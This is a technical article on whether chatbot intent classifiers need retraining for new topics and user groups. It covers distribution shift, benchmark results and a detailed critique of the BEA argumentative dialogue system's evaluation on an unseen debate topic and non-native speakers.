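# Whether intent classifiers need retraining for new topics and user groups

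## What an intent classifier does and what a new deployment changes

An intent classifier is the part of a conversational system that identifies what a user wants. It assigns each utterance (one typed message or spoken turn) to an intent, which is an action or request from a list that the system's designers fixed in advance. For example, it assigns "What's my balance?" to the intent *account balance*, so the system looks up the balance. Voice assistants, banking chatbots and customer-service lines all rely on this step, as do some systems built on large language models (LLMs), the text generators behind products such as ChatGPT. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) studies classifiers that sort prompts into mathematics, code and general text so that each prompt can go to a suitable model.

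Designers build an intent classifier for a particular deployment, meaning one installation with its own topics, intents and users. Eventually somebody wants to use it elsewhere, for example when a bank opens in a second country or a bookshop starts selling tablets. Whether the classifier then needs retraining depends on what the move changes and on what counts as retraining, so the claim that one training run is enough may be true only for some moves.

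### From utterance to action

A customer might ask a bank's assistant, "Tell me why my topup wouldn't go through?" *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) gives this question as an example of the intent *failed top-up*.

If the customer spoke, automatic speech recognition (ASR) first turns the audio into text. *MASSIVE* (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022) describes this arrangement as the foundation of Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant. *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems* (Atuhurra, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2024) points out that one model can instead be trained to go straight from audio to intent. When speech recognition is a separate step, every later step works from the transcript, including any errors in it.

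The next component is the encoder, a neural network already trained on large amounts of general text, such as BERT or RoBERTa. The encoder turns the utterance into a vector, h, which is a list of numbers (1,024 of them in the large version of BERT). Utterances with similar meanings should get similar vectors. This is much of the reason to hope that a classifier will cope with new users, but it isn't guaranteed.

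A small final layer, the classification head, multiplies h by a matrix W and adds a vector b. W has one row for each intent in the training data, so the result, z = Wh + b, holds one score per intent. The softmax function then turns the k scores into shares between 0 and 1:

p(intent i | utterance) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

Say the bank has only three intents, and the head gives the top-up question a score of 0.5 for *lost card*, 3.0 for *failed top-up* and 2.0 for *reverted top-up*. The exponentials are 1.65, 20.09 and 7.39, which add up to about 29.1, so the shares are 0.06, 0.69 and 0.25. The system compares the largest share with a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, it explains the failed top-up, but if it is 0.7, it asks the customer to rephrase. Google Cloud documents the same rule for Dialogflow CX, its commercial tool for building chatbots. The best-scoring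 intent counts as a match if it reaches the threshold, and otherwise the software raises a "no-match" event.

The shares always add up to 1, whatever the customer said, and depend only on the differences between scores. An intent can therefore get a high share even when every intent scores badly. If the head gives −4, −1.5 and −3 for a request that the bank's assistant cannot handle, softmax still returns 0.06, 0.77 and 0.17, and the request clears the stricter threshold that the genuine one failed. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, illustrate the result with a personal-finance assistant that mistakes an out-of-scope request, one matching none of its intents, for a supported one and gives an unrelated answer instead of a fallback reply.

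### The standard test sets

A handful of public collections of labelled utterances come up again and again in this field:

- ATIS holds spoken questions about air travel. Hemphill, Godfrey and Doddington, in *The ATIS Spoken Language Systems Pilot Corpus*, began it in 1990 with two hidden people playing the part of the computer, and the version now in use has 26 intents.
- CLINC150, from Larson and colleagues, has 22,500 queries covering 150 intents in ten domains, plus 1,200 out-of-scope queries.
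- Banking77, from Casanueva and colleagues, has 13,083 customer-service questions from banking under 77 finely divided intents, some of which overlap.
- MASSIVE has a million voice-assistant utterances in 51 languages under 60 intents; professional translators adapted them from English.
- xSID, from van der Goot, Sharaf and colleagues (2021), in *From Masked Language Modeling to Translation*, tests 16 intents in 13 languages, one of them the South Tyrolean dialect of German, with training data in English only.

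ATIS has little use left as a benchmark. *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (2021) found reported accuracies above 99% and cites an estimate that 2.5% of the intent labels are wrong. A model that matches such labels 99% of the time has probably learned some of the mistakes. xSID is still growing, and *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks* (2025) uses a version that adds Central Bavarian and Swiss German.

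### Ways to build a classifier

The oldest intent classifier design still in common use counts words instead of using an encoder. It gives less weight to words that appear in many messages (a scheme called TF-IDF) and feeds the weighted counts to logistic regression, which is the same softmax head with these counts in place of h. Words that never occurred in training have no effect on the prediction.

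Fine-tuning an encoder means attaching a head and adjusting the whole network on labelled examples. A variant that takes less compute freezes the encoder and trains only the head. Casanueva and colleagues compared the two on Banking77, using frozen encoders that had been pretrained on conversation. With ten examples per intent, the frozen encoders reached 85.2% accuracy and a fully fine-tuned BERT reached 83.4%. With all the training data, the frozen encoders reached 93.4% and BERT reached 93.7%.

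A classifier without a head stores the vectors of its labelled examples, finds those closest to the new utterance's vector, and copies their label. "Closest" usually means highest cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The system can assign a new intent as soon as somebody adds labelled examples of it to the store. *REIC* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid built for Amazon's customer service, which fetches the nearest examples and has a fine-tuned LLM choose among their intents.

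Finally, one can prompt an LLM. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) give their models a role description, the full list of intents, an instruction on the output format, and the utterance. This setting is zero-shot, meaning the model gets no labelled examples of the task. The list of intents is ordinary text that anyone can edit.

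Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, ran all four designs on the same data. Their accuracies, in percent, were:

| Classifier | ATIS | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 95.2 | 80.9 |
| Fine-tuned encoder (RoBERTa) | 95.9 | 89.1 |
| Nearest labelled example, all training data | 86.2 | 75.1 |
| Nearest labelled example, five per intent | 28.1 | 64.2 |
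| Prompted LLM (Claude Haiku 4.5), no examples | 84.1 | 88.5 |

The ATIS column needs careful reading because about 71% of the test questions belong to the single intent *flight*. A program that always answered "flight" would beat the five-example version by more than 40 points. In a domain this narrow, counting words works nearly as well as any other method. CLINC150 is more informative. On that dataset, the LLM with no training data is statistically level with an encoder trained on 15,250 labelled queries. The LLM is also much slower, with a median of 981 milliseconds per request against the encoder's 2.4.

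These models are small, and the ranking changes with the choice of model. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) tested larger encoders on eight classification tasks, including Banking77 and MASSIVE. The best encoder with nearest-example lookup averaged 90.8, and the best LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 85.2. One pass through the full benchmark of 37 tasks cost $154 with the LLM and 14 cents with the encoder. The comparison deliberately gave labelled training examples to the encoders but not to the LLMs. An encoder's lead of this kind depends on having labels, which a new deployment often lacks.

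Public test sets may also overstate how well all the models perform. On Amazon's own customer-service queries, Zhang and colleagues measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed requests and false matches. A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.516, their hybrid 0.572, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model prompted without examples, 0.227.

### What a move can change

Write x for an utterance and y for its correct intent. Then p(x, y) is the probability that a message picked at random in some deployment is x and means y. It factors in two ways:

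p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each wording occurs, p(y|x) is what a given wording means, p(y) is the mix of requests, and p(x|y) is how people phrase a given request. Training fits a classifier to the p(x, y) of one deployment. Any difference between that distribution and the one it is used on is a distribution shift.

New wording or new topics change the distribution of messages, p(x), but not which intent is correct for a given message, p(y|x). Suppose a retailer's classifier learned *track order* from messages about books, and a customer of the retailer's new pharmacy writes "has my prescription shipped yet". The phrasing is new, but the correct intent is still *track order*. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of generalisation tests, calls this covariate shift and describes it as the easiest shift to tackle without additional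 training. Much of the difference in how dialect speakers and non-native speakers write is also covariate shift.

A new mix of requests changes p(y). In the week after a payment outage, complaints about failed top-ups might rise from one message in fifty to one in three, while customers word them as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) motivate *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* with medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. In an epidemic, the share of ill patients jumps but the symptoms of the illness stay the same.

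Sometimes the same words mean something different in a new deployment, so p(y|x) changes. "There's a problem with my charge" is a billing dispute at a bank and a flat battery at a scooter-hire firm. The 2022 taxonomy gives an example from product reviews, where "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for mascara. This kind of shift is easy to miss because the classifier can confidently give an answer that is right by its old labels but wrong in the new deployment.

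The list of intents can also grow. Zhang and colleagues describe two branches of Amazon's customer service. Their training data for goods from third-party sellers contains around 70 distinct intents, while for Amazon's own devices and digital products there are more than 800 combinations. A customer with one of those devices may need an agent who can run diagnostics on it. For each new intent, p(y) was zero in training and is now above zero. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) explains that a classifier will file new requests under old intents if it assumes every message fits a known one. The survey distinguishes between classes that designers know about but have no examples of and classes that nobody foresaw. Designers can add the known classes to a prompt right away, but someone has to notice the unforeseen ones first.

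Papers use "label shift" to mean different things, so it is safer to describe the change plainly. Lipton and colleagues and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) use the term for a change in p(y), while the 2022 taxonomy uses it for a change in p(y|x), which others call concept shift.

A new deployment usually changes several things at once. A bank that opens in another country gets new phrasing, a different mix of problems and probably some products that the old intent list never covered. One change can also cause another. After the outage, a vague message about missing money is more likely to concern a failed top-up than it was the week before, so a shift in p(y) has changed p(y|x) for ambiguous messages. Translated test sets such as MASSIVE and xSID miss most of this because each language inherits the English requests and intents. They mainly measure the effect of new wording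 and cannot show whether people in Jakarta would have asked for the same things.

### What counts as retraining

The easiest response to a move is to do nothing, and for some moves that is correct. The next easiest is to reset the threshold, which leaves the weights unchanged but requires some labelled messages from the new deployment to find a good value. Larson and colleagues set theirs by trying values on held-out queries and keeping the best.

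Editing the list of intents is easy if an LLM reads the list from a prompt. Amazon Lex, another commercial chatbot builder, has an option that uses an LLM this way, and AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU* advises customers to pick self-explanatory names such as "BookFlight", drop stray tags like "Dev" or "Test", and write a description for every intent. The list is harder to edit with a classification head. Merging two intents only means treating two outputs as one, but adding an intent requires a new row in W and a way to set the weights in that row.

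Intents are usually defined by examples. Google Cloud recommends at least 10 to 20 training phrases per intent. Adding a phrase can affect other intents. In an example from Google Cloud's documentation, a designer adds "international calling" to the phrases the assistant should reject, to protect an intent about international travel, and thereby also blocks the intent about international calling. In a nearest-example system, new phrases only need to be added to the store. Other systems are then fine-tuned, which is retraining in the strict sense. This can take very little computing. Casanueva and colleagues trained and evaluated a classification head for all 77 banking intents in 65 seconds on a dual-core processor, with ten examples per intent.

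Collecting and labelling a new dataset is one of the more expensive ways to adapt an intent classifier. CLINC150 has 100 training queries for each intent, about as many as Larson and colleagues thought a team with a limited budget could gather. For its 150 intents, people had to write and check 15,000 training sentences.

How much a team has to do depends on what has changed. A new mix of requests may need no new labels, because the method of Lipton and colleagues estimates the new proportions from the classifier's outputs on unlabelled messages and corrects for them. If the deployment adds an intent, adjusting a threshold is not enough, because the head can't output an intent it has no row for. Where familiar words have changed their meaning, the old labels for them are wrong, and somebody who knows the new deployment has to supply the right ones. The effect of new wording is the hardest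 to predict, because it depends on whether the encoder already places the unfamiliar phrases near the familiar ones, which a team can find out only by measuring.

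## A chatbot trained once and tested on a new topic and on non-native speakers

In *Natural Language Understanding for Argumentative Dialogue Systems in the Opinion Building Domain*, Abro, Rach and colleagues (2021) tested the intent classifier of BEA, a chatbot that discusses controversial questions, on a debate that was absent from the training data and on people whose first language isn't English. From this small experiment, they concluded that the model "has to be trained only once for each system" and needs no further training for new topics or user groups.

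### Six intents and a tree of arguments

BEA ("Building Engaging Argumentation") helps people form an opinion without trying to persuade them. Its material on a topic forms a tree. The root is a claim, such as "Marriage is an outdated institution", and every other node is an argument that supports or attacks the node above it. Users move around the tree, ask for reasons and react to what they read, and BEA estimates their overall opinion from those reactions.

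In the 2021 version a user could do six things, which are the classifier's six intents:

- *stance*: ask for BEA's current estimate of the user's opinion
- *exit*: end the conversation
- *level up*: go back to the argument one step higher in the tree
- *why*: ask for the reasons behind a particular argument
- *prefer*: favour a particular argument over the others
- *reject*: disagree with a particular argument

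When the intent is *why*, *prefer* or *reject*, BEA also has to work out which argument the user means. For example, "I don't buy the point about religion" expresses *reject*, and BEA must identify the argument about religion to mark it down. Abro and colleagues used one model to identify the intent and another to identify the argument.

The intent classifier is a fine-tuned BERT with a BiLSTM added before the classification head. A BiLSTM is a small network that processes a sequence once in each direction. Here it processes the vectors of all the words and passes its output to the head, which in the usual design takes a single vector from BERT. In the revised version of the preprint, which has the main results, the head also takes a vector from the second model.

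The second model, the argument matcher, turns the utterance and each argument under discussion into vectors, then picks the argument with the highest cosine similarity to the utterance. It has no classification head. Abro and colleagues trained it on the STS benchmark, a public collection of sentence pairs scored for how close they are in meaning, and added word vectors from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense knowledge. The matcher therefore needed no examples from BEA's debates.

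This division of labour is much of the reason BEA can take on a new topic. The marriage debate has 72 nodes, according to *Towards Building a Spoken Dialogue System for Argument Exploration* (Aicher, Gerstenlauer and colleagues, 2022). A single classifier with a separate intent for every pairing of request and argument would need 3 × 72 + 3 = 219 intents. A debate on nuclear weapons would need a new set, with training examples for each intent. BEA's classifier uses the same six intents for every debate, so developers can add a topic by loading another tree.

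### What the participants wrote

The training and test data came from an online survey. Two hundred native English speakers in the UK gave 1,616 usable responses through the crowdwork site Clickworker, and 15 Chinese master's and PhD students gave another 143.

Each participant saw three arguments and a series of instructions. One instruction was to express agreement with the argument that "nuclear weapons had become a source of extreme risk". After seeing four examples, participants put the request into their own words. The survey blocked copying and pasting, required at least five words in any response that referred to an argument, and included a question to catch people who weren't paying attention.

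The participants in this experiment didn't talk to BEA. The researchers chose what each participant would ask for and which argument it concerned, and the participants supplied only the wording. This produced clean labels but limits what the study can show about culture. People from different countries might want different things from a debating chatbot, or be more or less willing to contradict it. The researchers fixed these choices in advance, so cultural differences could appear only in the phrasing.

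Two of every three arguments were about marriage. The rest were about whether all nations have a right to nuclear weapons and about the sale of violent video games to minors. Abro and colleagues trained on these two topics and tested on marriage. The British test set has 1,032 utterances, which leaves fewer than 600 for training.

### Intents on an unseen topic

These are the accuracies on the survey data, in percent, for different amounts of training data:

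| Classifier | 10 examples per intent | 30 examples per intent | All training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 59.6 | 69.1 | 73.1 |
| Frozen BERT with logistic regression | 56.4 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 70.5 | 84.8 | 89.3 |
| Fine-tuned BERT with BiLSTM and matcher's vector | 73.4 | 86.6 | 89.7 |

A classifier that only counts words gets 73.1% of the intents right on the marriage debate, a topic it wasn't trained on, presumably because people say "agree", "why" and "go back" in any debate. Frozen BERT adds only three points, and fine-tuning it adds another 13. General pretraining therefore helped little on the new topic until the encoder was also trained on the six intents. Casanueva and colleagues' frozen encoders did much better on banking questions, but they had been pretrained on conversation.

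The custom architecture matters much less. With all the training data, it beats plain fine-tuned BERT by 0.4 points, or about four utterances out of 1,032. The gap is 2.9 points with ten examples per intent, so the extra parts may be worth having when labels are scarce. But 73.4% is a poor score for a six-way choice, and it varied by a couple of points depending on which examples were randomly chosen. A classifier that is trained only once therefore needs a few hundred utterances to learn from.

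These numbers don't measure how much accuracy the model lost because the topic changed. Measuring that would require comparing 89.7% with the score of a similar model that had also trained on the marriage debate, using the same test utterances. The revised preprint has no such model. A score of 90% would mean the new topic made almost no difference, while 95% would mean it roughly doubled the error rate.

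The first version of the preprint came closer to an answer. It included a model trained on a random half of the responses from all three debates and tested on the other half, next to one trained on weapons and video games and tested on marriage:

| | Mixed topics | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| Intent F1, word counts | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Intent F1, BERT with BiLSTM | 0.90 | 0.89–0.90 |
| Argument matching accuracy | 0.93 | 0.89 |
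| Intent and argument both right | 0.86 | 0.82 |

(The new-topic F1 for BERT is 0.90 in one of that version's tables and 0.89 in another.)

The comparison is imperfect because the mixed model had about 800 training utterances, the new-topic model had fewer than 600, and the two were tested on different data. Still, the new-topic model's intent score was almost the same, despite less training data and an unfamiliar debate. This is fair evidence that these six intents carry over from one debate to another. It is weaker evidence about larger changes of topic, because all three topics are formal debates with the same kind of argument tree and the same survey instructions. The section "New topics with the same intents" covers tests with more topics and with topics that differ more from each other.

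The four-point drop in the overall score seems to come from the argument matcher. This makes sense, since matching arguments depends more on the topic than recognising "I disagree" does. In the first version, Abro and colleagues used SBERT, a version of BERT built for comparing sentences, and fine-tuned it on survey responses from the two training debates. It scored 0.89 on marriage. In the revised version, an SBERT model trained on general sentence pairs scores 94.0%, and their own matcher, trained on the same pairs, scores 95.2%. The evaluation sets may differ somewhat, so the five-point gain is approximate. Still, it looks as if training the matcher on particular debates made it worse at a new one, and that removing this training fixed the problem.

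Matching was also rather easy here. The matcher got 477 of 501 utterances right (95.2%), while averaging the GloVe vectors of the words in each sentence, a 2014 method that ignores word order, gets 467 right (93.2%). With three candidate arguments and a rule that responses must have at least five words, most participants probably reused a telling word or two from the argument they meant. People in real conversations often don't reuse such words. In a sample dialogue from the later spoken version of BEA, the user accepts an argument with "This sounds reasonable to me". That reply shares no content with the argument, so "this" can be identified only from the state of the conversation.

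### Native and non-native speakers

For the second half of the claim, Abro and colleagues ran the model on the responses of the Chinese students, with no further training:

| | UK speakers | Chinese students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent F1 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 1.0 |
| Argument matching accuracy | 95.2 | 89.7 | 5.5 |
| Intent and argument both right | 87.7 | 87.3 | 0.4 |

They found no significant difference in the overall score and wrote that this proves the system robust to differences in language proficiency. The finding is correct, but the proof doesn't follow from it, because a sample of 143 utterances cannot rule out a substantial difference. The standard error of the gap between two proportions is:

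√(0.877 × 0.123 / 1,032 + 0.873 × 0.127 / 143) ≈ 0.030

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 0.4-point difference, from about −5 to +6 points. The data are therefore compatible with a failure rate for non-native speakers anywhere from about five points lower to six points higher than for native speakers. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

Even this interval is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 143 utterances were independent. They came from 15 people who wrote nine or ten each, and someone who phrases one request oddly tends to phrase others oddly too. If the correlation between utterances by the same person were only 0.1, the interval would run from about −7 to +8.

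The overall scores also compare different mixtures of requests. The paper's count of test utterances shows how many of them needed an argument as well as an intent:

- UK speakers: 812 of 1,032, or 79%
- Chinese students: 96 of 143, or 67%

An utterance like "please end the discussion" can fail only at the intent step, while "I agree that marriage is a religious institution" can fail at either. The students' test set had more of the easy kind. To see how much this matters, let I be the intent accuracy (F1 is close enough), M the matching accuracy, and a the share of utterances that need an argument. If the two models make their mistakes independently, the share with everything right is:

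overall = I × [1 − a × (1 − M)]

For the UK speakers this gives 0.898 × [1 − 0.787 × 0.048] = 0.864. For the students it gives 0.888 × [1 − 0.671 × 0.103] = 0.827, which would fall to 0.816 if they had needed an argument as often as the UK speakers did. From the component scores, one would therefore expect a gap of nearly five points on the same mix of requests, but the published gap is 0.4 points.

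The students' overall score of 87.3% is surprisingly high given their other two scores. With 143 utterances, an intent score of 88.8% means about 16 wrong intents, and the overall score means about 18 failures in total, which leaves two utterances with the right intent and the wrong argument. But a matching accuracy of 89.7% on 96 utterances means about ten wrong arguments, so the other eight would have to be among the 16 utterances with the wrong intent. If the errors were independent, only about one would be. Some overlap is natural because a garbled sentence can make both models fail, but eight out of ten is a lot.

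A simpler explanation may be that argument matching was scored on only 501 of the 812 British utterances that needed it, so the rows of the table may not all describe the same utterances. The first version of the preprint reported 83% overall for the students, with component scores of 0.89 and 0.88, which is close to what the formula predicts. The component scores are safer to rely on, and they suggest that non-native phrasing barely affected intent classification but may have doubled the argument-matching errors, from about 5% to 10%. With so few students, even the matching gap could be due to chance, since its interval runs from roughly −1 to +12 points.

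The 15 postgraduate students are a narrow sample of non-native English speakers. They wrote their answers, with time to think and examples to imitate. If they saw the same mixture of debates as the British participants, about a third of the arguments they wrote about were on weapons and video games, topics the classifier had trained on. Customers with basic English who type in a hurry or speak to the system aloud are a much harder case, and this experiment has no data on them.

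### BEA after 2021

Aicher and colleagues kept using the classifier when they gave BEA a spoken interface in 2022. They repeated the claim that new topics and user groups need no new training, and mentioned non-native speakers in particular. However, they retrained the classifier because the spoken version had 13 possible moves instead of six. They split *why* into two moves, one for supporting and one for attacking arguments, and users could now express indifference or ask how many arguments they had seen. The researchers wrote about 15 example utterances for each move themselves.

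This is consistent with the 2021 conclusion, which covers new topics and users but not new intents. But 15 examples per intent is not many. In the 2021 experiment, the six-intent classifier scored 73.4% with ten examples and 84.6% with twenty, and telling 13 moves apart is probably harder.

Twenty German users then tried the spoken version and a version with a drop-down menu. They preferred the spoken version but rated its accuracy 3.23 out of 5, compared with 4.07 for the menu. Aicher and colleagues attributed the lower rating to speech recognition errors, though their logs also showed that the classifier had mistaken or missed some intents. The users also expressed themselves differently from the survey respondents. Sixteen of the 20 gave reasons for their opinions, with remarks such as "There are still many marriages which show commitment and respect." Nobody in the 2021 survey had been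 told to argue back, and the classifier has no intent for a user's own argument, so at best it can treat such a remark as a *reject*.

By 2024 the intents had changed again. In *BEA*, Aicher, Weber and colleagues (2024) describe a typed version with the same BERT and BiLSTM design, in which users press a button to agree or disagree, so the classifier no longer has to recognise those two intents. For one study they recruited only native speakers, from the UK, the US and Australia, to avoid language-barrier effects. This was sensible, since the study was about something else, but it suggests they may not have considered the language question settled.

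The classifier was supposed to handle new topics without retraining, but both later versions of BEA still discuss whether marriage is an outdated institution. The list of intents, however, changed each time. The same may well happen with a company's chatbot, because designers keep thinking of new things that users should be able to do. Each addition again raises the question of whether to retrain the classifier.

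### Keeping intent apart from content

The 2021 design separates what the user wants done from what it concerns, and that separation is worth copying. A bank could have one intent for *block card* and a separate step that identifies which card, so a new card product would require only a new entry in a list. This works as long as the new product supports the same actions as the old ones. If customers can also lend the new card to a relative, adding the card to the list won't give the chatbot an intent for lending.

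BEA's separation is incomplete, however, because its intent classifier still takes the whole utterance as input, including the words that describe the argument. If people in the training data mostly rejected arguments that mention "risk", the classifier could learn to treat "risk" as a sign of *reject* and then misclassify replies in a debate where people agree with such arguments. The survey reduced this problem by asking for every kind of reaction, but data from real conversations would not be so balanced.

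Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2024), from the same group, dealt with the problem more directly in *Enhancing Model Transparency*. Their chatbot explains the predictions of another AI model, such as why it would reject a loan application. Before fine-tuning BERT, they replaced the names and values of that other model's inputs with placeholders. A question about why a high credit amount helps an application becomes one about why a high *something* helps, and looks the same as a question about age in a model that predicts who survived the Titanic. This keeps the classifier from learning to depend on topic words, but a separate step must find and replace them, so part of the work of adding a topic moves to that step.

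The chatbot needed this classifier because it had gained new kinds of questions that its old keyword matching did not cover, so here too, new intents prompted the work. In a study with 32 people, the chatbot ran on both topics, credit and the Titanic. Users found it fast and easy to use, but their ratings suggested that its responses needed to be much more accurate. Those ratings cover the whole system, so they don't show how often the classifier caused the inaccurate responses.

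A later version of this chatbot added diabetes risk as a topic. *Towards a Deeper Understanding*, by Feustel, Schindler and colleagues, includes a sample dialogue in which a user asks how a loan's duration affects the chance of acceptance, and the chatbot replies with information about the loan's purpose. The chatbot probably identified the intent correctly, because background information was the right kind of answer, so the exchange would be scored as correct on intent accuracy even though the content was wrong.

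The group has started using LLMs for the content. Feustel, Schindler and colleagues used ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini to write short texts on credit and diabetes, and a separate program extracted arguments from them. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) compared LLM-written explanations with the chatbot's existing fixed templates. In the diabetes and credit system, a separate language-understanding component still identifies what the user wants. Its designers, three of whom had also worked on the 2021 study, list robustness "across domains, languages, and user groups" among the requirements for real applications and describe it as a remaining challenge.

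## New topics with the same intents

A classifier can keep working when the topic changes if the words that express the intent are separate from the words that name the topic. In "tell me more about the travel card", the first four words express a request for information, and replacing "the travel card" with "fixed-rate mortgages" would not change the intent. A classifier that relied only on the intent words would work on any topic. But nothing in training forces it to ignore topic words, because training rewards whatever predicts the labels, and topic words often do that quite well within a single deployment.

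### How topic words become evidence for an intent

Suppose a bank trains a classifier on 100 messages that report a fault and 100 that ask for information. Its card customers mostly report faults and its mortgage customers mostly ask questions:

| Messages that mention | Report a fault | Ask for information |
|---|---|---|
| "card" | 90 | 10 |
| "mortgage" | 10 | 90 |
| "tell me" | 10 | 60 |
| "failed" | 50 | 10 |

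One simple design, naive Bayes, gives each word or phrase this weight:

weight = ln(share of fault reports that contain it ÷ share of information requests that contain it)

The weight for "card" is ln(90/10) = 2.20. The weights for "mortgage", "tell me" and "failed" are −2.20, −1.79 and 1.61. The classifier adds up the weights in a message and calculates the probability of a fault report as 1 / (1 + exp(−total)).

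"Tell me more about the travel card" scores 2.20 − 1.79 = 0.41, so the classifier wrongly labels it a fault report, with probability 0.60. That label was reasonable for the old data. If people phrase their requests the same way for both products, 9 of the 15 training messages with both "card" and "tell me" reported faults ("tell me why my card was declined"). The label becomes less reliable when the bank launches a travel card and people who don't own one start asking about it. If the training data had contained as many questions as faults for each product, "card" would have had a weight of zero, and the probability of a fault would have been 0.14.

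If the bank adds car loans, a customer might write "my loan payment failed". Naive Bayes ignores the unfamiliar word "loan", and "failed" alone gives a fault probability of 0.83, so the classifier correctly predicts a fault. An encoder places "loan" near "mortgage", so "loan" may take on some of the weight of "mortgage". If it takes on the full weight, the log-odds of a fault are 1.61 − 2.20 = −0.59 and the probability falls to 0.36. Real encoders don't store one weight per word, so the effect is rarely this simple. Still, pretraining can spread a shortcut to words absent from the classifier's training data.

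### A limit on the error after a move

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a two-class classifier h that moves from a source deployment S to a target deployment T:

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the share of messages that h gets wrong in the old deployment.

The second term measures how much the old and new messages differ for a given family of classifiers (for example, all possible settings of the word weights). Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the old messages and some share of the new ones. The distance d is twice the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs. In the bank example, two classifiers that differ only in their weight for "loan" agree on every old message. If 30% of the new messages mention loans, and the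 two classifiers give the word huge weights in opposite directions, they disagree on all of that 30%, so the second term is at least 0.3.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any one classifier in the family could achieve. Ben-David and colleagues expected it to be small for product reviews, since one classifier could count praise as positive and complaints as negative for every product. It is large when the same words need different answers in the old and new data. Suppose "there's a problem with my charge" makes up a tenth of the messages at both the bank and the scooter-hire firm, but needs a different answer at each. Any classifier that sees only the words is wrong about that tenth at one or both of them, so λ is at least 0.1.

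The formula gives no usable number for a particular deployment. Estimating λ requires labelled messages from the new deployment, and a team that has enough of them can measure the classifier's error directly. The distance is also hard to compute, because finding the worst pair of classifiers is computationally intractable even for simple linear models. Ben-David and colleagues approximated the distance by training a classifier to tell old messages from new ones, treating the deployments as further apart the easier this was. But this approximation can be lower than the true distance, so using it in the formula doesn't give a guaranteed limit on the error.

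The numbers are hopeless anyway. For a move from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews, the approximate distance alone was well above a half, which is the error rate of tossing a coin. Estimating the distance from m unlabelled messages per deployment also adds a sampling allowance:

4 × √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of classifiers is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. The classifiers used 1,600 word features, so v = 1,601, and there were 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product. With m = 5,500 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 9.3, but an error rate can't exceed 1.

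The formula gives a worst case, so a high value doesn't predict failure. The 0.3 for loans would be there even if the bank's classifier got every loan message right. The formula is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong. The approximate distance also has some practical value, since products further from clothing made worse training data for clothing reviews in the review experiments. A team could use that distance to rank possible moves without labelling anything, but it would have to run a test to learn the size of the loss.

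### Tests that leave one topic out

The usual test trains a classifier on several domains and tries it on one that was left out. Gung, Moeng and colleagues (2023), in *NATCS*, did this with simulated customer-service calls in five domains. Pairs of people acted out the calls from instruction sheets, except in insurance, where one person wrote both sides. The labels were five dialogue acts, such as the customer stating a request or the agent asking for a detail. These are the F1 scores of a fine-tuned RoBERTa, in percent:

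| Domain tested | Trained on the same domain | Trained on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| Finance | 84.8 | 87.8 |
| Insurance | 85.6 | 83.3 |
| Travel | 85.5 | 82.4 |
| Health | 86.8 | 79.3 |
| Average | 85.5 | 83.7 |

The average loss is less than two points. Nearly all of it comes from acts that the classifier missed, since recall fell from 85.9 to 82.4 while precision stayed at about 85. Banking and finance gained, presumably because the classifier tested on each had been trained on the other. Health had no similar topic in the training data and lost 7.5 points, which is a better guide for a company moving into a field unlike those its classifier was trained on.

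Two features of the test make transfer look easier than it often is. Four domains probably supply more training examples than one, so the extra data may have hidden part of the loss from changing topics. The labels are also coarse. Reporting a lost card and ordering a wire transfer both count as stating a request, so the classifier never has to tell them apart.

Gung and colleagues also tested on real calls to retail and finance companies, with different training data each time:

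| Training data | F1 on real calls |
|---|---|
| Real calls, same domain | 64.2 |
| Real calls, other domains | 59.6 |
| NatCS simulated calls | 54.1 |
| SGD | 31.6 |

SGD is a large collection of dialogues between customers and a bot, which a simulator outlined and people then paraphrased. Changing the topic lowered performance by 4.6 points, using simulated calls instead of real ones lowered it by 10, and using SGD lowered it by 33. Real callers use an average of 24 words in the turn where they state a request, compared with 14 in SGD, and only 28% of turns in real calls contain any of the five acts, compared with 61% in SGD. So a classifier may lose more performance when a company moves it from chat to phone on the same topic than when the company changes the topic and keeps it on the phone.

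*Towards Open Intent Discovery for Conversational Text* (Vedula, Lipka and colleagues, 2018) covers a larger set of topics. Its system, TOP-ID, marks the words in a message that name an action and its object, such as "reserve" and "seat", rather than choosing from a list of intents. Crowdworkers marked up 25,000 Stack Exchange questions in 12 domains, and the researchers left each domain out of training in turn. F1 on the missing domain ranged from 0.635 for household tips to 0.79 for a customer-management program, averaging 0.72. Adding labelled questions from that domain raised the average to 0.76, and no domain gained more than 0.065.

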